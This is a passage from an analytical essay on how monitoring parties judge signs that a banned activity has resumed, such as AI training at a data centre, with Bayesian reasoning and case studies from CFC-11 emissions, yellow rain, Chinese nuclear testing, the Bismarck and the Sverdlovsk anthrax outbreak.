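# How monitoring parties should respond to evidence that a restricted activity is resuming

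## The problem and its terms

When states or companies agree to stop or limit an activity, a monitoring party has to check whether they comply. The monitoring party may be another state, an international body or an independent evaluator. The state or company being checked is the inspected party. Under arms control treaties, environmental treaties and, more recently, proposals to limit artificial intelligence, the monitoring party has to decide what to do when there is a sign that the activity has resumed.

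Suppose the operator of a data centre has promised to train no new AI models there. Training is the computation that creates or changes a model, and inference is running an existing model, for example to answer users' questions. The operator may still use the site for inference or leave it idle. For months, the monitoring party's power meter has shown a load that rises by day and falls at night. Then the load climbs close to the site's maximum and stays there day and night for a week, much as it did two years earlier when the operator was training models at the site.

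The reading is suspicious, but its cause is uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes tamper-detecting meters that would report the energy use of individual chips over time, but adds that these meters cannot show what the chips are computing. The operator may be training a model, running a very large batch of permitted inference, or stress-testing replacement chips, or the meter may be faulty.

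The monitoring party's staff first have to judge what the reading shows, and whether they or the governments they answer to have reasons to prefer the harmless explanation. They must also settle how much evidence each possible response requires and how long they can safely wait for more. They can send a clarification request, a formal demand that the inspected party explain a suspicious fact by a deadline. They can also seek a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, and in the meantime a precautionary pause, a temporary halt of the suspected activity while they establish the facts. If the suspicion remains, someone has to choose between declaring a violation and keeping quiet, and then decide what follows detection, a question the American strategist Fred Iklé raised in 1961. For AI, it is also hard to settle what counts as evidence, which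 deadlines make sense, and what anyone can do under existing pledges and laws.

### Who watches, who judges, who acts

Monitoring means collecting information about an activity, such as by reading a meter, photographing a site from orbit or counting the chips at a site. Verification means using that information to judge whether the inspected party is keeping the agreement. It ends in a compliance judgment, in which someone with the authority to decide concludes that the party is in breach, that it is not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Enforcement means the measures that others then take to stop, reverse or penalise a violation. Usage varies between authors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, which includes monitoring.

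Monitoring can detect an activity without settling whether it violates an agreement. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the Cold War study *Verification: how much is enough?*, gives an example from SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified. An understanding attached to the treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry (the data that a missile transmits during a test flight) unless encryption impeded verification. From 1977 onwards, American newspapers and members of Congress reported more and more Soviet encryption, and in January 1984 President Reagan put it on a list of alleged Soviet violations. The encryption was easy to detect, but the negotiators had supplied only a vague criterion for telling acceptable encryption from unacceptable, so better antennas would not have settled whether it impeded verification.

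The chapter's general position is that monitoring can at best identify suspicious activities, while assessing compliance is far more subjective and depends on the political atmosphere. That is probably too strong for numerical obligations, such as a cap on missiles or chips, but it fits loosely worded obligations very well. An agreement that banned "training" without saying whether small adjustments to an existing model count would invite a dispute like the one over telemetry.

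International inspectors, national intelligence agencies, or both monitor the restricted activity. The agencies rely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence a state uses on its own to check another state's compliance. The phrase entered US-Soviet agreements with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. According to *Technology and politics*, none of the treaties that used the phrase defined it, partly because American officials did not want to discuss their more sensitive methods with the Soviet Union. The parties had promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, so every dispute over what the phrase covered was also a dispute over which methods were protected.

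A political council often makes the compliance judgment. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspectors report what they find, and a Board of Governors made up of member states decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. In a two-party treaty without such a council, each government judges the other. Enforcement falls mostly to individual states, acting alone or through the UN Security Council. The engineer who reads the meter in a data centre would therefore seldom make the accusation, and whoever does make it may be unable to impose a penalty.

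### Resumed and new activity

Unlike a party starting an activity for the first time, a party resuming it has staff who already know how to do the work, and often still has the equipment. Its breakout time, the time a violator needs after restarting to gain what the agreement exists to prevent, is therefore short.

A halted AI training run can be finished much faster than a new one, because developers save copies of a model while they train it. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Suppose a developer planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on a cluster that delivers 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second (both figures are invented). The whole run would take about 58 days. If the agreement halted it four-fifths of the way through and the developer kept the last saved copy, the remainder would take less than 12 days. A procedure that gave the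 operator a month to answer a first question would be too slow, because the run could finish before the answer was due.

A newcomer, by contrast, has to acquire buildings, a power supply and compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, which is mostly specialised chips in data centres. Outsiders can see much of this. Harack and colleagues consider satellites and intelligence work useful for following the broad shape of another state's activities, such as its investments in compute and electricity, but of limited use for learning what its computers are calculating. A party that resumes training on machines it already owns skips construction, the phase outsiders observe best.

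The earlier activity also helps the monitoring party, because it left a baseline of power records from past training runs, an inventory of chips, and a picture of which machines exchanged data with each other. In the example above, the week of steady load is suspicious largely because it resembles other weeks in the site's own history, a comparison the monitoring party could not make at an unfamiliar site.

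It is less certain how long the baseline will stay useful. Harack and colleagues deliberately work from pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. If either assumption holds, a resumed training run could be smaller or more scattered than the earlier one and might not resemble the old records. An operator who knows what the monitors recorded last time can also avoid repeating it. If the agreement allows a party to keep its chips and engineers, their presence is not evidence of a breach, no matter how much it shortens the breakout time.

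### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm occurs when the monitoring party treats a compliant party as a violator. A missed violation is the opposite error, treating a violator as compliant. A false alarm can interrupt lawful work and needlessly expose secrets to inspectors, and it makes the next accusation harder to believe. A missed violation gives the violator the time it needs to resume the restricted activity.

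If the evidence stays the same, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose, for example, that analysts combine each week's readings from the data centre into a single suspicion score. The score averages 0 in weeks of permitted work and 2 in weeks of training, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The analysts have to choose the score above which they will treat a week as one of training.

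| Score that triggers the alarm | Weeks of permitted work wrongly flagged | Weeks of training missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

Because the two bell curves overlap, moving the line reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Better evidence reduces both. If the monitoring party adds a second meter of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, and averages the two scores, a line at 1 produces about 8% of each error instead of 16%. The second meter may add almost nothing if it shares a design flaw with the first, or if both depend on a cable that the operator controls.

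The same model illustrates three terms needed to weigh evidence. With the line at 1, an alarm occurs in 84% of training weeks and 16% of permitted ones, so it is about five times as probable if there is a violation as if there is none. This ratio is the alarm's likelihood ratio. The probability of a violation after an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how probable a violation was before the new evidence arrived. Each response has its own action threshold, the probability of violation above which that response is worth its drawbacks. A polite question does little harm if the operator is innocent, so a modest suspicion justifies it, but cutting off the operator's supply of chips on the same suspicion would be reckless.

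### What an AI agreement could limit

AI commitments come in three kinds, which limit the compute a party holds, the training it carries out, or the deployment (release or use) of finished models. Resuming a restricted activity looks different under each kind of commitment.

A limit on compute applies to a stock of physical chips. Acquiring or hiding chips above the cap would violate it, whatever the chips calculate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board regards compute as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because it is detectable and measurable, and because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board concedes one weakness, which is that a developer can rent capacity in another country.

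A limit on training is harder to verify because it concerns what the chips do, and the same chips can be used for training and inference. Specialists disagree on how hard it is. The board lists the division of compute between training and inference among the properties that outsiders can verify today or in the near future. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about who is being verified. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence services will use the computers for secret work, while the board's list includes what a cooperative developer could demonstrate. The board says that verification between geopolitical rivals would first require hardware that withstands tampering. It reports expert estimates for building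 verification into the chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The more cautious rating is therefore safer for planning a treaty between rivals.

Limits on deployment govern who may use a model or what they may use it for. Breakout time is shortest here because the model already exists and the violator only has to load it onto chips. Permitted and forbidden inference may also look identical from outside. In the extreme case of AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues consider verifiability very limited today and expect it to remain limited after five years of work.

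The significance of the steady load in the data centre therefore depends on the agreement. It may indicate a breach of a limit on training, but it would matter little if the parties had only capped the number of chips.

### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, the public record contained no binding international limit of any of these kinds. Draft treaties exist, including a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global cap on compute. The British government hopes for an international "pact" at the G20 summit of November 2027, but according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, few people know what form it would take. Leading American companies have signed an accord with the White House, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes it as nonbinding. CNA's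 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its first deadlines as 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for a compliance review by an independent committee of each company's board. Binding rules do exist within single jurisdictions, including the European Union, where they rest largely on audits and developers' own reports. The United States also restricts the compute that China can obtain, but China never agreed to these limits. In November the United States extended them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

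The dialogue between the United States and China has not produced a binding limit either. Each government announced it in its own words in September 2026, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both passages promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but neither contains a limit. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would be a limit on deployment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement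 released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details of their content or timing. There may be a confidential text, but under the published wording, Washington could use the incident channel to ask Beijing about a suspicious data centre, and Beijing would have no duty to answer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

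## Judging what a first signal shows

Before Washington asked Beijing about a suspicious data centre, its analysts would have to work out how suspicious the centre really was. They could do most of this from their own records, in five steps:

1. Record the signal and the baseline. Analysts keep the raw reading and write down what the same instrument normally shows at that site, and how much it varies.
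2. List the innocent explanations, including a fault in the instrument.
3. For each explanation, and for a violation, write down what else ought to be visible if it were true.
4. Look for the evidence on which these predictions differ.
5. Check whether the sources are independent, which means that no single mistake or lie could account for all of them.

The third step is the easiest to skip, because the signal fits every explanation on the list. For example, a stress test of replacement chips should follow a delivery of chips, but a training run doesn't have to, so delivery records may be more useful than another week of power readings.

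### Bayes' rule and the base rate

In an invented example, inspectors watch 1,000 sites, 2% of which are violating an agreement. A certain signal appears at 60% of the violating sites and 5% of the compliant ones, so its likelihood ratio is 12. This means that 12 of the 20 violating sites and 49 of the 980 compliant sites produce the signal. Of these 61 sites, only about 20% are violating the agreement. The percentage is low, even though the signal is much more common at violating sites, because there are so many more compliant sites.

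The theorem behind this calculation is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

In the example, 2/98 × 12 is about 0.245. Dividing 0.245 by 1.245 turns the odds back into a probability of about 20%.

If a second, independent signal has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds rise to about 1.47 and the probability of a violation to about 60%. But if the second report only repeats the first, for example because an allied intelligence service has passed on the same satellite image as its own, it would have arrived whether or not the site was violating. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

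Many real cases fall in between. Suppose the second signal appears at 60% of violating sites and 10% of compliant sites overall, but at half of the compliant sites that have already produced the first signal, because hot weather triggers both instruments. For a site that has already produced the first signal, the second signal's likelihood ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2, and the probability of a violation rises only to about 23%. Analysts therefore need to know how often the second signal appears at compliant sites that have already produced the first, because the rate among all compliant sites can be badly misleading.

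The absence of a signal is also evidence. In the first example, 40% of violators and 95% of compliant sites produce no signal. The ratio is about 0.42, so the absence of a signal lowers the probability of a violation from 2% to just under 1%. If the instrument was not sensitive enough to detect the violation, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays the same.

The base rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Few agreements have a long enough record of violations to estimate it from, and analysts who distrust the inspected party will assume a higher rate than those who trust it, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several values.

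| Base rate | After the first signal (ratio 12) | After a second, independent signal (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 27% |
| 2% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 57% | 89% |

Two governments can agree on every reading and still draw different conclusions. More independent evidence brings those conclusions closer together, though the governments may still differ on how sure they must be before acting.

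### CFC-11

Atmospheric scientists went through much the same steps when a banned gas, CFC-11, began to reappear, though they didn't calculate a probability of violation. CFC-11 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers once used it widely in insulating foam, and old foam and cooling equipment still leak it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Emissions should have kept falling as the old stock leaked away.

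In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) tracked the gas using air measurements from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. They calculated that annual emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes (25 ± 13%) above the 2002–2012 average.

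Earlier projections had the decline speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, but it did not. Montzka and his colleagues used their measurements from those years as the baseline for judging the rise. Comparing it with the projections would have made it look larger.

They then considered what else could have slowed the decline:

| Innocent explanation | What it predicts | What the researchers found |
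|---|---|---|
| A faulty instrument | Other instruments do not show the slowdown | All three NOAA measurement systems showed it |
| Changes in air circulation | The slowdown appears in simulations with constant emissions | Circulation explained part of the slowdown but not the growing difference between hemispheres |
| Faster leakage from old foam and equipment | Emissions rise first in developed countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s | US emissions declined from 2008 to 2014, and the global leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years |
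| Accidental production while making other chemicals | Small amounts, most of which factories capture | Too little to explain the rise |

Circulation was the hardest of these to deal with. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in how air moves there can slow its removal without anyone emitting more. The researchers simulated the atmosphere with emissions held constant after 2012, and CFC-11 declined faster in the simulations than in reality. The simulations also failed to reproduce the observed 50% growth in the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. Most emissions occur in the north and take time to spread south, so extra emissions would widen this difference. The researchers still conceded that circulation might account for as much as half of the rise in emissions they had calculated.

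Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also gave a clue to the location. Two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Wind models traced the polluted air back to eastern Asia. The paper named that region, without accusing a country, and concluded that the emissions probably came from new, unreported production, which would be inconsistent with the treaty.

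Most of this evidence came from a single agency, however, and its three measurement systems could share an error.

A different kind of evidence followed within weeks. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought chemical samples online in China and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that factories use to make foam. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), the group also suggested that some manufacturers had secretly gone back to the banned gas because the price of substitutes had risen after China began to phase out a legal one in 2013. EIA estimated Chinese emissions at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year, within the 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes that the atmospheric study implied for the world.

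The samples were largely independent of the air measurements, since an error at a NOAA station could not explain CFC-11 found in a drum in China. The matching totals deserve less weight, because EIA made its estimate after the atmospheric figures had appeared. UN Environment (2018) announced in June that investigations by EIA and the *New York Times* pointed to eight Chinese factories. Before counting these as two independent sources, an analyst would want to know whether EIA and the newspaper had relied on the same factories and witnesses.

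At a meeting of the treaty parties in July 2018, China's delegation praised the scientific paper but condemned EIA's report as "baseless accusations" that rested on unreliable sources. By then China had followed up on 19 companies that EIA had named. Yang, who attended the meeting, records that nine showed no evidence of CFC-11, one was awaiting test results and nine were still under investigation. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production* summarises a later letter in which the Chinese embassy in London reported 12 companies with no CFCs, one with CFC-11 and six still under investigation. The authorities had also found two companies producing CFC-11.

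From August to October 2018, China inspected 1,172 companies. It found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes in total. At the next meeting, in November, it admitted that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was extremely weak.

At that meeting, the parties sought more evidence and left innocent explanations open instead of declaring a violation. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, which they adopted, asked the treaty's scientific panel to report on the emissions and its technical panel to look into possible sources, including new production and old stocks. It gave governments until 1 March 2019 to submit relevant data, and asked all parties to enforce the phase-out and report any potential breaches that might have contributed to the emissions.

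In May 2019 Rigby and colleagues published measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, much closer to the suspected source. Pollution from the mainland produced spikes of CFC-11 at both stations, and the spikes grew after 2012. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, stations outside Asia showed a pattern consistent with declining regional emissions. Rigby and colleagues attributed an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was about 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because the monitoring stations cover only parts of the world.

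A centre under China's environment ministry replied that large-scale use of CFC-11 in the country was "impossible". Its two main arguments, reported by Hou (2019) in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, were that the inspections had found no large-scale use, and that the foam industry's purchases of legal chemicals matched its output of foam from 2011 to 2017, so it could not also have been using an illegal one.

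Neither argument was very strong. The match came from the industry's own association, and companies secretly using CFC-11 would have had good reason to balance their books. The inspections were better evidence, since 29.9 tonnes is less than half a percent of 7,000. But inspectors could seize only what was in a building that day, while the 7,000 tonnes leaked out over a year. They also arrived after months of publicity, when a sensible producer would already have removed its stock. Small seizures were therefore likely even if illegal production had been large. The centre had a fair point about the considerable uncertainty in the quantities and locations, and it said that China was planning its own monitoring network.

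### The fall in emissions

The atmosphere soon provided another test. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, reported that global emissions had dropped by 18 ± 6 gigagrams a year between 2018 and 2019. This time they had data from two independent global networks, and both showed the change. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) puts the results together, in gigagrams a year:

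| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

For the global column, researchers know the change between periods better than the level in any one period, although the errors look almost as large as the changes. Much of the error comes from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. This uncertainty pushes every year's estimate in the same direction, so it mostly cancels out when researchers subtract one period from another. In the same way, a power meter that always reads 5% too high can still reveal a sudden rise in power use.

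The revised estimate of the global rise was 13 ± 7 gigagrams, less than two standard deviations from zero. That figure alone would be weak grounds for an accusation. The overall case for illegal production was much stronger because the difference between the hemispheres, the pollution reaching Hawaii, the spikes in Korea and Japan, and the samples from the foam factories all supported it, and a single error was unlikely to have produced them all.

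The fall in CFC-11 emissions further strengthened the case for new production, because old foam in thousands of buildings would not suddenly stop leaking. Park and colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which factories usually produce alongside it. Emissions of both from eastern China changed in a similar way to those of CFC-11, as expected if factories had started production and then stopped.

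It is less clear how much of the fall the inspections caused. Yang credits China's enforcement campaigns, and Montzka and colleagues also think enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. But emissions from eastern China were already lower in 2018 than in 2014–2017, and production there seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the campaign began in August 2018. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall, so part of the fall probably happened elsewhere, in places nobody has identified. Global emissions in 2019 may still have been 2 to 24 gigagrams above what they would have been without illegal production.

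The inquiry was careful but slow. The treaty's scientific panel's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) dates the start of the rise to 2013 and the first public report to 2018, about five years later. Only six months of that passed between the journal receiving the paper on 7 November 2017 and publishing it on 16 May 2018. Most of the delay came before the paper was submitted, while a small change became distinguishable from natural variation. Tracing much of the rise to two Chinese provinces took another year.

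Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totaled 120 to 440 gigagrams by 2019 and will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. That delay is short compared with the decades the recovery takes, so detecting the emissions late did limited damage. The damage would have been far greater if the emissions had continued.

### Yellow rain

The United States was less careful in September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described a yellow substance that fell from the sky and made people ill. An American laboratory had found mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, on a sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government concluded that aircraft were spraying mycotoxins as a weapon.

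The yellow spots contained large amounts of pollen. The biologists Matthew Meselson and Thomas Seeley and their colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large swarms and defecate in flight. Many of the pollen grains were empty shells, as they would be after a bee had digested them. In 1984 the scientists went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. Most later tests by other laboratories did not confirm the toxins.

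American officials had not ruled out bee droppings before they made the accusation. Bees leave yellow spots containing pollen, so finding more of these spots was little evidence of chemical weapons. The toxins could have helped officials distinguish between the two explanations, but only if the laboratory's result was reliable and officials knew how often the moulds that produce those toxins grew on local plants. The refugees' accounts were not necessarily independent, since many refugees had lived together in camps and could have heard each other's stories.

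The bee explanation does not account for every illness that the refugees described, nor does it rule out an attack. The United States never formally withdrew the charge. But Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that the episode led many American allies to conclude that Washington could not be trusted to keep its evidence straight. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing a violator. A weak accusation gives such governments an excuse to dispute the next one, even if the new evidence is good.

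### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

A recent dispute over nuclear testing is harder to judge because the physical signal is small. China announced a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1996. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock shakes less.

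The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its head, Robert Floyd, responded that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China rejected the accusation as groundless and said the United States was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests.

Later in February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, and that it was very probably an explosion. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were too small for it to determine the cause with confidence.

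Floyd's first statement is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem. The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller or well-muffled test could have escaped identification, so the network's failure to identify one should only slightly lower the probability that one took place. That failure is much better evidence against a large explosion.

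The American seismic evidence is also limited. The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the American official and the CTBTO were interpreting the same recording, which counts as only one piece of evidence. To estimate its likelihood ratio, an analyst would need to know how often small earthquakes or mining blasts in the region produce similar traces, and how often a muffled test would. Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing different types of seismic waves, but this is hard when the waves barely rise above the background noise. The United States may have other intelligence, such as intercepted messages or satellite images, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check.

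Radioactive gas or debris from the site could show whether the explosion was nuclear. The treaty allows on-site inspections to look for these traces, but only once it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

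## How sound evidence comes to be explained away

The tremors near Lop Nor may have been too faint for outsiders ever to identify. But capable people have misread much stronger evidence, even when they wanted the truth and had no political reason to keep quiet about it.

Analysts who explained away sound evidence usually started with a belief about the inspected party. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, and that this is often sensible. An analyst who changed her mind about a country after every odd report would usually be wrong. But the habit protects mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones, especially when contrary facts arrive one at a time and each seems too small to matter. In the files, this habit appears as a series of extra assumptions, each written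 down after a contrary fact came in and useful only for explaining that fact.

Analysts can also be wrong about how well an agreement deters cheating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences and the large radars that could guide them. American officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar, because the United States would almost certainly detect it. The Soviet Union later built one near Krasnoyarsk anyway. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet leaders assumed that the American response would be tolerable.

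### The *Bismarck*

In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, Germany promised to keep its fleet to no more than 35% of the size of Britain's. The naval treaties of the time also capped battleships at 35,000 tons, and Germany declared that the *Bismarck* met the cap. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Admiral Erich Raeder had told his architects to design a 45,000-ton ship. Published figures for the finished ship vary. The Battleship Bismarck Website gives 43,978 metric tons, about 24% over the cap.

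A small excess would have proved little, because warships often gain weight as navies add equipment. By the same site's figures, Britain's own *King George V*, begun six months after the *Bismarck*, was about 9% over 35,000 tons. An excess of 24% is much harder to explain that way.

Germany also understated the ship's draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so if two hulls have the same length, width and general shape, the one that sits higher is lighter. The false draught made the false tonnage look right, but the British also had to explain why Germany would want such a large ship to sit so high in the water. They concluded that Germany had designed it for the shallow Baltic, where its likely enemy was the Soviet Union. This fit their existing belief that Germany's new battleships were not meant to threaten Britain's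 trade on the open seas.

The German government supplied both the tonnage and the draught, so their agreement was very little evidence that either figure was accurate. The Baltic explanation was no better as evidence, because the British had worked it out from the same figures.

Some naval intelligence officers in the Admiralty already doubted the Germans in 1937, and the historian Maiolo argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Nazi Germany was more rational and more complex than earlier studies suggest. An agreement that kept the German fleet small might have been worth having even if Germany cheated on the size of individual ships. The false figure for the *Bismarck* also lost much of its legal importance before the ship was finished, because Japan's withdrawal from the treaty system allowed the remaining signatories to build battleships of up to 45,000 tons. The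 British would still have been better off knowing the ship's true size, since they might have to fight it.

### Three anomalies, three separate answers

Suppose analysts notice three odd things about a data centre whose operator has promised not to train models. Its power load stays high all night, its cooling equipment is running harder than usual, and engineers who left after the halt have returned. Each of these has a 30% chance of occurring at a site that is complying. Three analysts in separate offices each look into one, and each correctly reports that there could well be an innocent explanation.

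If three anomalies each have a 30% chance of occurring at an innocent site, and they are independent, the chance that all three occur there is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. None of the analysts has made a mistake, but the three inquiries were closed separately, and nobody listed the anomalies together or calculated their combined probability.

The 2.7% is the probability that a compliant site would show all three anomalies, not the probability that the operator is innocent. Suppose that 2% of sites are in violation, and that each anomaly occurs independently at 80% of violating sites. All three then occur at 51% of violating sites. Dividing 51% by 2.7% gives a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the probability of a violation from 2% to 28%.

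The result changes a great deal if one innocent event can cause all three anomalies. The operator may be replacing its chips, for example, and testing the new ones day and night with the help of its former engineers. In every row of this table, each anomaly taken alone still occurs at 30% of innocent sites:

| How the anomalies arise at innocent sites | Chance of all three at an innocent site | Probability of a violation |
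|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 28% |
| One event at 20% of sites causes all three; elsewhere they arise independently | 20% | 5% |
| They always occur together | 30% | 3% |

When an operator accused of cheating attributes several warning signs to one innocent cause, such as replacing old chips, the monitoring party has good reason to check that explanation, just as the operator has good reason to offer it. If the operator can show neither delivery records nor the discarded chips, the explanation loses most of its credibility.

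The analysts must also count the indicators that looked normal. If they watched 20 independent indicators, each with a 30% chance of looking odd at an innocent site, they would expect about six oddities there, and the chance of at least three would be about 96%. Picking out three oddities and multiplying their probabilities would therefore make almost any site look guilty.

### Tests that change after the result

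Analysts can also protect a belief by changing the method used to test it. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a critic of arms control with the Soviet Union, accused American scientists of this in an article kept in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). A treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Senator James McClure believed that at least 15 Soviet tests since 1976 had probably exceeded the limit. Wallop claimed that in 1977 some of the geophysicists who estimated the yields were distressed that their results kept indicating Soviet violations, and successfully lobbied for a more lenient method. But Senator Joseph Biden cited two geophysicists who thought the original method was miscalibrated.

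The calibration problem was real, because seismic waves travel better through some kinds of rock than through others. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by 0.75, and the rock under one test site makes every reading 0.3 too high. The estimated yields will then be about 2.5 times too large, so a lawful 100-kiloton test will look like a 250-kiloton one. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions directly at each other's test sites, and the results supported a correction for the geology. Wallop may have been right that some scientists disliked the old results, but their new method was still better.

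The dates in a file can show that someone changed a standard after seeing the evidence, but not whether the change was wrong. It is more useful to check whether the people asking for better evidence say what it would consist of and what result would change their minds. If they never do, more evidence is unlikely to satisfy them.

Sometimes a standard weakens without anyone proposing to change it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those shuttles had returned safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

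A monitoring party can build the same mistake into its software. Suppose an alarm sounds when a data centre's power use is more than 10% above its average over the previous six months. An operator who raises the load by 2% a month will never be more than about 7% above that average, so the alarm will stay silent. After two years the site will be using 61% more power. A baseline fixed on the day the agreement began would have set off the alarm in the fifth month.

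### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies came to believe that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits biological weapons but permits defensive research, so an escape alone would not have proved a violation.

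*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) summarises the declassified reports. In October 1979 the CIA had only rumours and thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts then went back through satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency knew that many victims had worked at a ceramics factory near the compound. The US agencies rejected the meat explanation throughout the 1980s.

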